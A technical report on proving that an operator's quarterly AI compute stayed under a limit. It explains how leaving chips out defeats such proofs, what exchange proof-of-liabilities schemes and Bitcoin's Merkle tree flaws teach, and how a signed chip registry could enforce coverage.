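# Proving that a compute threshold claim covers every registered AI accelerator

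## The claim, and how leaving out chips defeats it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Governments have begun to regulate developers by how much of that arithmetic they use, partly because computation is easier to observe than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites and a lot of power, states can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Most of the rules set a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms for international agreements, defines a compute threshold as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed.

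Suppose a limit applies to the total computation an operator's chips perform in a quarter. The threshold claim is the operator's statement to a regulator, which could be a domestic agency or a treaty body, that it stayed under the limit. Handing over the figures for every chip would show whether the claim is true, but it would also reveal how large the operator's clusters are, how busy they are and roughly when a big training run began. Few companies would volunteer that information, and rival states would be even less likely to.

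Several proposals therefore aim to prove the total without showing its parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes accelerators that would sign verified claims about their own activity. Software could then combine these claims into a statement such as "this model took less than X operations" without revealing the exact figures. In the version considered from here on, each chip keeps and signs a usage counter, which is a running total of the operations it has performed. The operator collects the signed readings and proves that they add up to less than the limit.

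The operator collects the reports from its own chips, so it can leave some chips out and the proof will still verify. Preventing this requires a registry that lists every accelerator that must report, with one entry and one public key per chip. Many of the necessary parts exist in published hardware designs and in other fields with the same problem, but no published system appears to combine a compute threshold proof with a chip registry.

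### The cryptographic tools

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that give the same string.

A **commitment** fixes a value without revealing it. The simplest kind hashes the value together with a long random number. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the value by trial and error, and the hash stops the committer from switching to another value later. The Pedersen commitment suits totals better. It encodes a value x with a random number r as g^x · h^r, where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two such commitments gives g^(x₁+x₂) · h^(r₁+r₂), a commitment to the sum, so a regulator can add up readings it cannot see.

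A signer creates a **digital signature** with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. Here, the chip signs its own reading.

A **Merkle tree** condenses a long list into one hash. To build it, you hash each entry, then keep hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To show that an entry is on the list, the prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level and the checker recomputes the path to the root. For 100,000 entries this inclusion proof takes 17 hashes, because 2^17 (131,072) is the first power of two above 100,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) uses Merkle trees in a proposed protocol for checking training runs. The developer publishes the Merkle root of its dataset and can later prove that a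 batch belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest. An inclusion proof establishes only that an entry is on the list, and reveals nothing about entries the prover hasn't mentioned.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a checker that a statement is true while keeping some of the inputs private. The prover and checker first agree on a relation, which is a precise set of conditions that the public and private inputs must jointly satisfy. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a valid proof certifies that the encoded relation holds, under the security assumptions of the proof system. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much more computation. The proof shows nothing about the registry unless the relation includes a condition that refers to it.

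A **range proof** is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two bounds. To show that a total T is below a limit L, the operator proves that L − 1 − T lies between 0 and a modest upper bound. The upper bound matters because these systems compute modulo a very large prime, so a negative result wraps round to a very large positive number. If L is 10^26, an upper bound of 2^87 − 1 allows every valid difference and excludes the wrapped ones.

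### Leaving out 20,000 chips

A hypothetical operator has 100,000 accelerators. This scale is realistic, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses to train a model. Each chip performs 1.2×10^21 operations over the quarter. That averages about 1.5×10^14 per second, or about 15 percent of an H100's rated peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The fleet's total is 1.2×10^26 operations, which is 20 percent over the limit of 10^26.

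Now the operator submits readings from 80,000 chips and says nothing about the other 20,000:

80,000 × 1.2×10^21 = 9.6×10^25

Suppose the agreed relation requires that every reading carry a valid signature from a genuine accelerator and that the readings add up to less than 10^26. Both conditions can hold when chips are left out. Every chip counted correctly, every signature is genuine, and the range proof passes because the total of the included readings is below the limit. But the regulator wrongly concludes from the proof that the whole fleet stayed under the limit.

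The operator can leave out fewer chips and still get under the threshold if some chips do much more work than others. If every chip did 1.2×10^21 operations, the operator would have to leave out at least 16,667. But suppose 5,000 chips did 5×10^21 each and the other 95,000 did 10^21 each. The total is again 1.2×10^26, and leaving out the 5,000 busy chips, one in twenty, brings it down to 9.5×10^25. Those may well be the chips on the training run that the regulator cares about.

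Counting the readings does not reliably reveal missing chips. If each chip sends one commitment and an operator leaves out 20,000 of its 100,000 chips, the regulator receives 80,000 commitments and has no reason for suspicion unless it already knows the total. Even a regulator who knows the total can be fooled, because the operator could leave out its busy chips and make up the count by submitting the readings of idle chips more than once.

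A proof has coverage if every registered chip contributed exactly one valid reading. This report doesn't call that property "completeness" because cryptographers already use the word for something else. To them, completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover with a true statement can convince the checker, and soundness is the guarantee that a false statement will almost never pass. The proof about the 80,000 readings leaves out chips, but it violates neither guarantee because its statement about those readings is true. Auditors and policy writers use "completeness" to mean that nothing is missing. Ansari, for example, names completeness as the main limitation of cloud billing records, because each provider's records cover only that provider and leave out chips on a company's own premises.

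### What has to be true for the claim to follow

The regulator wants to get from a proof about some readings to a conclusion about a fleet. No published protocol sets out the steps in this form, but five premises are enough:

1. The registry lists every chip the operator uses.
2. Both sides use the same, current registry root, the single hash at the top of a Merkle tree built over the registry.
3. Each listed chip contributed exactly one reading for this period.
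4. The readings are correct.
5. The readings sum to less than the limit.

The reasoning is short. Write U for the set of chips in use, R for the set of chips on the registry, xᵢ for the number of operations chip i performed and L for the limit. Since no chip performs a negative number of operations, adding chips to a sum can never lower it, and so

Σ xᵢ over U ≤ Σ xᵢ over R < L.

The first inequality needs U to lie inside R, which is premise 1. The two sets need not be equal, so the conclusion still holds if the registry also lists chips the operator never switched on, though getting readings from those chips is a practical problem. The second inequality needs the sum in the proof to be the sum over R, with nothing dropped, repeated or out of date. Premises 2 to 4 ensure that, and premise 5 supplies the limit.

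The 20,000 missing chips could make any one of the first three premises false, and the regulator would receive the same total of 9.6×10^25 in each case. If nobody ever registered the chips, premise 1 fails. Cryptography can't fix this, because a chip that never entered the list leaves no gap in it. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as manufacturing or sales records. If the chips joined the registry in March and the operator proves its claim against the root from January, premise 2 fails, even though every chip on the January list reported. If the chips are on the current list and the operator dropped them, premise 3 fails. Cryptography can catch this with a set-equality argument, which proves that two committed lists hold the same entries in any order. Premise 3 also needs the words "for this period", because a signature from a quieter quarter stays valid indefinitely and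 could otherwise be reused.

Premises 4 and 5 are assumptions throughout. Premise 5 is a small assumption, since range proofs are standard, but premise 4 is a much larger one because of the chips now on sale.

The literature on chip governance recognises, usually in passing, that the claim depends on a list. When Petrie and colleagues discuss training limits, they think their hardware could support the claim that no model above a threshold was ever trained on "a particular set" of devices. How an outsider would know that the set is the whole fleet is a separate question, which premises 1 to 3 divide into parts.

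### Why the direction of the claim matters

Leaving out chips helps an operator only when it wants the total to look small. If the claim were that a fleet performed *more* than some amount of compute, leaving out chips would make the claim harder to prove, and a total that exceeded that amount without them would still prove it. The danger would be an operator submitting readings from chips that do not exist or submitting the same reading twice.

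Much of the work on verifying training concerns fabricated computations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer that produces all the commitments itself can fabricate a consistent set for computations that never took place. They propose an independent witness, a device on the network cables between machines that hashes the traffic as it passes. This is a good defence against fabrication, but it does little about a cluster that has no such device on its cables.

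Another family of proposals reverses the claim. Under compute accounting, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it, the operator shows that its chips were busy with permitted work, adds up that work and compares the total with everything the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a violation. The operator therefore wants a large total and has an incentive to disclose its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the idea to certificates that chips issue for their workloads, and argues that an operator could account for all its compute only by disclosing every certificate.

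However, the argument about certificates assumes that the verifier separately knows the operator's total compute, for instance because it knows the number of chips and the operator says that nearly all of them ran continuously. A chip the verifier doesn't know about adds nothing to the capacity that the operator must explain, so the omission problem moves from the readings to the list of chips. Compute accounting also works poorly when chips are underused. The 100,000 chips in the example could have performed about 7.8×10^26 operations in the quarter if they were H100s running at peak. Even a full account of the 1.2×10^26 they did perform would leave more than six times the limit unexplained. Declared work also may not match what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5×10^25,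 because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Usage counters avoid the last two problems because they record idle time as idle and recomputation as work, but they again let an operator support its claim by leaving out chips.

### A fleet limit is different from a legal threshold

The compute thresholds now in law apply to a single model, and none of the laws below limits how much compute a fleet may use in a quarter.

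In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this figure within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

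California's figure is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, uses the same figure and also counts later training. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

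If a fleet claim is true, the fleet's total for the quarter is below 10^26. A regulator can then conclude that no training run on those chips exceeded 10^26 in that quarter, because every run is part of the total. A total above 10^26 does not show that any training run exceeded it, since a fleet can pass 10^26 just by answering users' queries.

A run may also span fleets. If two operators each devote 6×10^25 operations to the same model, both can truthfully report a total below 10^26, even though the model used 1.2×10^26. A run that straddles two quarters has the same effect, as does later fine-tuning by another company. A fleet total just under 10^26 could also include nine separate models above the European figure. In the example, the 20,000 missing chips performed 2.4×10^25 operations, more than twice that figure.

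Regulators currently have no technical way to check either kind of number. Ansari reviewed the rules of the EU, the UK and the US federal government, including a US executive order since revoked, and found that all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. California's SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

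### Present chips do not have trustworthy counters

Premise 4 assumes a chip that counts its own operations, protects the count from its owner and signs it, but nobody sells such a chip. Nvidia's H100 has internal counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware interfaces can access them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They think the H100's confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's workload from the host, does not fully solve this, because other researchers have already broken it at low cost.

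Better designs exist only as proposals. Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors all data and instructions entering and leaving. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key. Ansari also describes a design that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip itself, each drawing down a usage allowance as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

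Estimates of the wait for new chips are fairly close. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the full cycle for verification-grade custom silicon takes six to ten years, and offer their own protocol as a faster route that does not depend on such chips.

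Monfared and colleagues try to do without a trusted counter. A remote challenger sends the chip puzzles that take a known amount of work and times the answers, expecting a chip busy with something else to respond late. Monfared and colleagues present these timings as heuristic indicators of use and do not claim that they resist a determined adversary. They might help an inspector decide where to look, but they do not produce a signed operation count that a threshold proof could add up.

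## Who would notice a missing chip: the comparison with exchange liabilities

Cryptocurrency exchanges have faced the omission problem for more than a decade. An exchange pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and keeps its own record of how much it owes each person. If it loses the coins, it can keep trading until too many customers ask for their money back. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) cites the example of Mt. Gox, the largest bitcoin exchange until it went bankrupt after losing over $450 million in customer assets.

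An exchange can try to reassure its customers with a proof of solvency, which combines a proof of assets (what it holds) with a proof of liabilities (what it owes). The proof of liabilities closely resembles a threshold claim, because the exchange keeps the records, wants the total to look small and can shrink it by leaving customers out. Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, drafted a standard for audits in which, as with a threshold claim, the audited party gains nothing by overstating its total. They list uses outside finance, such as counting reports of offensive content.

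### Adding up four accounts

*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) credits the earliest design to the Bitcoin developers Maxwell and Todd. Their design is a Merkle sum tree, which adds up balances as well as hashing them. Suppose an exchange owes 30 coins to Alice, 50 to Bob, 20 to Carol and 100 to Dan, or 200 in total.

1. The exchange makes a leaf for each customer. The leaf holds the customer's balance and a hash of that balance, the customer's ID and a random number.
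2. It pairs Alice's leaf with Bob's, and Carol's with Dan's. Each pair gets a parent node, which holds the sum of the two balances (80 and 120) and a new hash computed from the pair.
3. It joins the two parents in the same way to make the root, which holds the total of 200 and a final hash. The exchange publishes the root.
4. Alice asks for her proof, and the exchange sends her the random number from her leaf, Bob's leaf without his name, and the Carol–Dan node. She rebuilds her own leaf, adds 30 + 50 = 80 and 80 + 120 = 200, recomputes the hashes along the way and compares the result with the published root.

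Alice also checks that neither balance she received is negative, because a fake account holding −100 coins would cancel out Dan's.

Now suppose the exchange enters 0 for Dan, so the root shows 100 coins. Alice's check still passes, since 30 + 50 + 20 = 100. Bob's and Carol's checks also pass, so only Dan can tell that something is wrong.

The early form of the tree had a worse problem. Each parent's hash covered the sum of the two balances below it but not the individual balances. *Breaking the binding* (Hu, Zhang and Guo, 2019) describes attacks that exploit this. The exchange can record 50 for the Alice–Bob node instead of 80, then tell Alice that her neighbour has 20 coins and tell Bob that his has none. Both customers arrive at 50 and compute the same hash. Neither can check the neighbour's balance against the neighbour's hash, because they don't know the random number used in it. If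 the exchange does this at every level, the published total falls to the largest single balance. In this example, the exchange owes 200 coins and reports 100, and all four customers' checks pass.

The fix is to hash the two balances separately, so that the exchange cannot show different pairs to different people. A tree of chip readings would need the same fix. Without it, an operator could include every chip and still understate the total.

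A second trick is to show two customers the same entry. *Privacy-Protecting Proof of Reserves without the Moon-Math and without the backup angst* (Todd, 2014) gives the example of a bank that points both Alice and Bob to the same bitcoin address as proof that it holds their money. Alice and Bob are unlikely to compare the addresses they were given. In a list of balances, a unique customer identifier in each entry prevents the equivalent fraud, and a chip's public key could do the same in a list of readings.

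### Later designs hide the balances

Maxwell and Todd's tree leaks the exchange's total to everybody. It also lets one customer, Alice, learn that another customer has exactly 50 coins. Dagher and colleagues report that some exchanges, including Kraken, gave privacy as a reason to hire a trusted auditor instead.

Their own scheme, Provisions, replaces the tree with a published list of Pedersen commitments, one for each customer's balance. The exchange privately gives each customer the random number behind their commitment so that they can check the balance inside it. Anyone can add up the commitments without seeing the balances, and range proofs rule out negative ones. The drawback is that, for an exchange with millions of customers, the proof takes a single machine a few hours and can approach 20 gigabytes.

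DAPOL+ puts the commitments back into a Merkle tree, so the exchange publishes only the root. Its forerunner, a draft standard by Chalkias and colleagues, suggests a tree with 40 levels, which has room for about a trillion customers. Padding the empty places with zero balances hides how many customers are real.

Binance, one of the largest exchanges, commits to its users' balances with an ordinary Merkle tree and uses a SNARK, a type of proof that is short and quick to check, to show that they add up to the stated total. An auditor can therefore check the addition without seeing any balances. Xin, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Notus* that Binance's 45 million users are too many for one proof, so it handles them in batches of several hundred. Mohamed and Karame cite a reported speed of about one minute for 700 users on a 32-core machine. At that rate, one machine would need about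 45 days for all of Binance's users, but less than two and a half hours for a list of 100,000 chips. Checking a signature on each chip's reading would take extra time.

Of these designs, Binance's is the closest to what a compute operator would need, because it separates the proof about the total from the commitment to the list. But none of them changes who can spot an omission. Dagher and colleagues write that an exchange that leaves out customers gets caught only if at least one of those customers checks. They call this limitation inherent, since their privacy goals require that nobody else can tell whether a customer's balance is in the total. Deng and Clark's *Xiezhi*, a much more recent design with shorter proofs, still lists it among the limitations common to proofs of solvency.

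### The odds that somebody checks

How well this works depends on how many customers bother. Suppose an exchange omits k customers, and each of them checks with probability p. One omitted customer fails to check with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the probability that none of them checks is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *LPOR*, Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to an exchange that omits 100 of its ten million users. If 0.01 percent of users check, the chance of detection is about 1 percent. It rises to 9.5 percent if 0.1 percent check, and to 99.4 percent if 5 percent do. The total number of users doesn't affect the result, because only the omitted users can notice the omission.

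Kim and colleagues use these figures to argue for their design, which publishes an anonymised ledger that people can read without running cryptographic software. They expect it to raise participation to between 0.5 and 5 percent. These rates are assumptions, and they did not measure how many people would use the ledger. The checks also happen in private, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 1 percent figure or the 99 percent figure applies to a particular exchange.

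Under the formula, an exchange is more likely to be caught the more customers it omits. Mohamed and Karame note that earlier researchers thought it enough for around 0.05 percent of users to check. At that rate, an exchange could omit about 9,200 customers before its chance of getting caught reached 99 percent. That is a small fraction of a very large exchange's customers, so the earlier view was reasonable if the exchange could not tell who would check.

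An exchange can also understate its liabilities between a customer's checks. Xin and colleagues describe an exchange that cuts a customer's recorded balance from 1,000 to 1 after the customer has checked it, reports a lower total for several periods, and restores the balance before the customer looks again. Their system, Notus, links each customer's records into a history, so a later check exposes the earlier change. Customers don't need to check every period, but somebody still has to check eventually.

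### Customers who agree to be left out

Multiplying the probabilities together makes sense only if the omitted customers are like a random sample and each decides separately whether to ask for a proof. But the exchange chooses whom to omit, and Chalkias and colleagues warn that it can learn from past audits which customers never ask for a proof and omit them. They suggest private information retrieval, which lets a customer fetch a database entry without the database's owner learning which entry it was.

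That protects customers who don't want the exchange to know their habits, but it doesn't help if the customer is part of the fraud. Mohamed and Karame describe what they call an off-the-books attack, in which an insolvent exchange makes a secret deal with Alice shortly before an audit. The exchange enters her balance as 0, which lowers its stated liabilities to an amount it can cover, and she agrees not to check. In return, she can withdraw her money before Bob, perhaps with a bonus. Bob checks his own entry, finds it correct and wrongly concludes that the exchange can pay him.

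If Alice later loses confidence in the exchange, she can still run the check and complain that it cheated her, and nobody can show that she agreed to the omission. Mohamed and Karame therefore argue that a rational customer would always accept such an offer.

The deal is less safe for the exchange, because every customer it approaches learns that it may be insolvent, and that customer could withdraw their money or tell others. A hundred secret deals with small customers are therefore unlikely, but one deal with a very large depositor might be enough.

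Customer checks give no protection against this attack. Alice's probability of checking is zero, and if all k omitted customers have made the same deal, the detection formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)^k = 0. In Kim and colleagues' most optimistic case, the chance of detection would drop from 99.4 percent to zero, even if all the other 9,999,900 users checked. Earlier schemes did not address this attack because their security models covered only what an exchange owes to honest users. Mohamed and Karame propose making customers sign every change to their entries, so that the exchange could list Alice's balance as 0 only if she had signed a change giving it up.

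### No chip has an owner who would complain

Customers and balances at an exchange correspond to chips and readings in a compute fleet. But the operator of a fleet owns the chips, runs the network that connects them and collects their readings, so it does not need a secret deal with anyone. No separate owner loses money when a chip's reading goes missing, so p is zero for each of the 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example, and the chance of detection is also zero.

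The incentives to check are also weaker than at an exchange. An exchange would gain the most by omitting its largest balances, but Dagher and colleagues expect the customers who hold them to be the most likely to check, since they have the most to lose. A compute operator would gain the most by omitting its busiest chips, and nobody has a particular reason to check those.

A chip with its own signing key has one advantage over an exchange customer, because it can produce evidence that outsiders can verify. People leave coins with an exchange partly to avoid managing cryptographic keys, so a customer who finds a wrong balance cannot prove it, and the exchange cannot disprove a malicious complaint. However, someone outside the operator still has to know that the chip exists and ask for its evidence.

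Together, an exchange's customers hold the complete list of its liabilities, one entry each. For a compute fleet, someone other than the operator must hold the list of chips. A regulator with its own list of 100,000 public keys could demand a proof that all of them contributed, and the proof would fail if even one key were missing. The regulator would not need the detection formula or an estimate of how many entries will be checked, but the protection would depend on how good the list is.

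Better hardware might restore part of the customer's check. A chip could be designed not to run in a new quarter until it had verified an inclusion proof for its last reading against a root signed by the regulator. An operator that left out a chip would then lose the use of it. This is an extrapolation from the exchange schemes. It wouldn't cover chips without the feature, and a regulator without a list still wouldn't know that a chip had stopped reporting.

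### Cloud customers are a partial exception

Some accelerators are known to an outsider because cloud companies rent them to customers. A customer with direct access to a rented chip could have it sign a random number, and the signature would show which public key the chip holds. After the quarter ended, the customer could ask the operator for an inclusion proof for that key's reading. If the operator couldn't provide one, the customer could give the regulator the chip's signature and the rental invoice, which is better evidence than an exchange customer has. The published exchange schemes don't cover this case, but the same reasoning applies.

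Cloud customers have little reason to check that the chips they rent are included in a compute total. An exchange customer whose balance is left out of the total may lose their savings, but a cloud customer loses nothing when a rented chip is left out, because the chip worked and the job finished. A regulator would probably have to require the checks or pay for them.

Large rentals also make detection look more likely than it is. Suppose an operator omits 10,000 chips that it rented to ten customers, 1,000 to each, and each customer independently has a 10 percent chance of checking. The probability of detection is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, because only ten customers decide whether to check. Treating the chips as 10,000 independent chances would make detection appear practically certain.

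More importantly, the operator knows which chips it has rented out and can omit the others. In the example fleet of 100,000 equally busy chips, it needs to omit 16,667 to get under the limit. Cloud customers could prevent this only by renting at least 83,334 chips and checking every one. In the uneven version of the example, an operator that used the 5,000 busy chips for its own training run could get under the limit by omitting 4,001 of them, even if customers rented and checked all of the other 95,000.

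A customer may also want to stay hidden. A company training a large model on rented chips might be glad if its usage were missing from the operator's total, which would put it in the same position as Alice. Many customers could not check even if they wanted to. Someone who sends queries to a hosted model never deals with a particular chip, and a company renting a cluster may not hear when the operator replaces a faulty one.

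Cloud customers could be more useful for finding unregistered chips. If a rented chip signs with a key that is not on the registry, the customer has evidence that the registry is incomplete, which an operator's proof could not provide.

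## What a registry root fixes and what it leaves open

To use a list of chips in a proof, the regulator and the operator need a short value that stands for that list and no other. A Merkle root can do this if everyone uses the same root and the registrar, the body that keeps the registry, builds the tree by the right rules. The registrar may be the regulator itself.

### What an entry contains

Several proposals describe chip registries in general terms. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* suggests recording each advanced chip's owner and the unique number its manufacturer already puts on it. *OHGOOD* proposes a compute governance body that would record the creation, transfer, rental and destruction of chips. Ansari rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

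None of these proposals specifies an entry that a threshold proof could use, but seven fields would be enough. The table shows them for an invented operator, Acme, in the first quarter of 2027.

| Position | Public key | Model | Maximum rate (operations per second) | Operator | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pk₀ | A | 10^15 | Acme | 4 Nov 2026 | – |
| 1 | pk₁ | A | 10^15 | Acme | 4 Nov 2026 | 10 Feb 2027 |
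| 2 | pk₂ | A | 10^15 | Acme | 4 Nov 2026 | – |
| 3 | pk₃ | B | 2×10^15 | Acme | 12 Dec 2026 | – |
| 4 | pk₄ | B | 2×10^15 | Acme | 1 Mar 2027 | – |
| 5 | pk₅ | B | 2×10^15 | Acme | 1 Mar 2027 | – |

The position is the entry's place in the tree, and it makes repeated entries easy to spot. The public key lets a checker confirm that a reading came from this chip, because only the chip can sign with the matching private key. A serial number can't do that because anybody can copy it. Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, according to Ansari. A registrar would probably record the serial number too, for physical inspections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors check each sampled chip's serial number against the one they asked to see.

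A chip's model and maximum rate limit how high each reading can be. At 10^15 operations per second, the figure Shavit uses for an H100, a chip cannot perform more than about 7.8×10^21 operations in a 90-day quarter. A higher reading would mean that the counter is faulty or that somebody has tampered with it.

The operator field determines whose claim the chip counts towards. A separate tree for each operator is simplest, because then every entry in the tree must contribute. In a shared tree, the proof would have to go through every operator's entries to pick out those of the operator making the claim. The two dates determine which quarters a chip must report for.

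### Building the tree

Acme's six chips fit in a tree with eight places. The registrar fills places 6 and 7 with a fixed marker that means "empty". H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

1. The registrar hashes each entry with a 0 in front: L₀ = H(0 ‖ entry 0), and so on up to L₇.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs with a 1 in front: N₀₁ = H(1 ‖ L₀ ‖ L₁), then N₂₃, N₄₅ and N₆₇.
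3. It joins those in pairs in the same way, giving N₀₃ for the left half of the tree and N₄₇ for the right half.
4. The root is H(1 ‖ N₀₃ ‖ N₄₇).

A change to any field of any entry changes the root. The inclusion proof for chip 2 consists of L₃, N₀₁ and N₄₇, the hashes a checker needs to compute the root from chip 2's entry. Someone who holds the full list needs no inclusion proofs, because they can rebuild the tree and compare roots. A registry of 100,000 chips would need 131,072 places, and rebuilding its tree would take 262,143 hashes, which a laptop can compute in less than a second.

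### Why inclusion proofs cannot show coverage

Suppose Acme submits readings from chips 0, 1, 2 and 4, with an inclusion proof for each, and leaves out chips 3 and 5. All four proofs pass, because all four chips are on the list.

The inclusion proofs establish that every chip that submitted a reading is on the registry. Coverage also requires that every chip on the registry submitted a reading and that each was counted once. Omitting a chip does not invalidate the inclusion proofs, because the remaining chips are still on the registry. Even an operator that submitted no readings would meet the inclusion condition, because it would have no reading from an unlisted chip.

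The inclusion proof for chip 2 contains L₃, the hash of an omitted chip's entry. But the checker uses L₃ only to recompute the root, which doesn't depend on chip 3's reading. Likewise, the operator in the earlier example could attach a valid 17-hash inclusion proof to each of its 80,000 readings, and the regulator would learn nothing about the other 20,000 chips.

The regulator needs inclusion proofs even if it knows that the fleet has 100,000 chips and insists on 100,000 readings. Without them, the operator could drop its 20,000 busiest chips, invent 20,000 key pairs and sign a reading of zero with each. An inclusion check would reject the invented keys because they are not on the registry, but it would accept repeated readings from idle chips. If the proof also shows that all 100,000 registry positions are different, the readings must cover every chip on the registry. A set-equality argument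 is an efficient way to show this.

Merging the inclusion proofs into one doesn't help prove that the claim covers every registered accelerator. *Efficient and Universal Merkle Tree Inclusion Proofs via OR Aggregation* (Kuznetsov, Rusnak and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which a combined proof is valid only if all of its component proofs are valid. That proof covers only the leaves the prover chose. The paper's own method produces one compact proof that works with any single leaf, which is convenient for blockchains but proves even less about the rest of the list.

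Kuznetsov and colleagues wanted to avoid sending every leaf hash to the checker, which would take 32 gigabytes for a tree with 2^30 leaves. The leaf hashes of 100,000 chips take up only 3.2 megabytes, so a chip registry can use methods that go through the whole list. Proving that a claim covers every registered chip requires such a method.

### How two lists can share a root

A proof of coverage is useful only if each root corresponds to only one list. A secure hash function alone does not guarantee this, as Bitcoin's developers discovered.

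Each Bitcoin block's header contains a Merkle root of the block's transactions. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the software pairs the last one with itself. *Full Disclosure* (Voight, 2012) explains that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. The lists [a, b, c, d, e, f] and [a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f] also share a root, and a similar pair exists for every length that is not a power of two. The flaw is known as CVE-2012-2459.

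An attacker could use the flaw to cut a computer off from the network. They would take a valid block, repeat some transactions without changing the root, and send the altered block to the victim. The victim's software would reject it for spending the same coins twice and record its hash as invalid. When the genuine block arrived with the same hash, the software would reject that too. Voight published the details once at least 80 percent of the network was protected. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* reports no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw, but it does report that a variant got back into the software in 2016 and that developers found and fixed another in 2023.

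If a registrar built Acme's tree the way Bitcoin does, the six-chip list would have the same root as an eight-entry list that repeats chips 4 and 5. Suppose Acme bought eight chips but two never reached the registry. Acme could show the eight-entry list to an inspector who expects eight chips, and both the count and the root would match. If chips 4 and 5 were idle, counting them twice would add nothing to the compute total. The inspector would catch the duplicates only by checking that each entry's position field matches its place in the tree.

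Explicitly marking empty leaves removes the ambiguity. Places 6 and 7 contain the "empty" marker, so a list that repeats chips in those places has a different root.

The registrar should also sign the number of places and the number of chips together with the root. Bitcoin's block header leaves out the number of transactions, so a program that has only the header cannot determine how deep the tree should be. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, avoids this problem. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines a tree with no padding, whose shape depends only on the number of leaves, and has each log sign that number along with the root. A registry could use either this design or a tree with a fixed number of places and explicit empty leaves. The fixed-size tree is more convenient for zero-knowledge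 proofs, because many proof systems need a relation of fixed size.

The 0 and 1 in front of the hashes prevent a different confusion, between leaves and inner nodes. Bitcoin hashes transactions and inner nodes in the same way, and an inner node's hash always covers 64 bytes, so a 64-byte transaction can pass for an inner node. An attacker can craft one whose second half equals the hash of a fake transaction, and then "prove" that the fake is in the tree, one level further down.

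*Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that this takes about 2^81 steps, followed by another 2^40, and cites other estimates as low as 2^60. Finding two transactions with the same hash would take about 2^128 steps. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* describes how forged proofs could also remove everyone's voting power in Core Chain, a separate blockchain that relies on Bitcoin inclusion proofs.

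In a chip registry, the equivalent forgery would be an invented chip that passes the inclusion check and reports zero in place of a busy one. Laurie and colleagues prevent this by prefixing each leaf with a 0 byte and each pair with a 1 byte before hashing, so the input for a leaf can never match the input for an inner node.

### Dense, sorted and sparse trees

Acme's tree is dense, meaning that new chips take the next free place. The registrar can give a short proof that a chip is on the list, but can prove that a chip is absent only by going through the whole list. With short proofs of absence, a cloud customer who suspects that a rented chip is unregistered could ask the registrar about the chip's key and get an answer that anyone could check against the signed root. Sorted and sparse trees both allow such proofs. The figures below are for 100,000 chips.

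| Tree | Where an entry goes | Proof of inclusion | Proof of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Next free place | 17 hashes | The whole list |
| Sorted | In order of public key | 17 hashes | Two neighbouring entries and 16 to 32 hashes |
| Sparse | A place calculated from the key | 256 hashes, or fewer with compression | The same, for an empty place |

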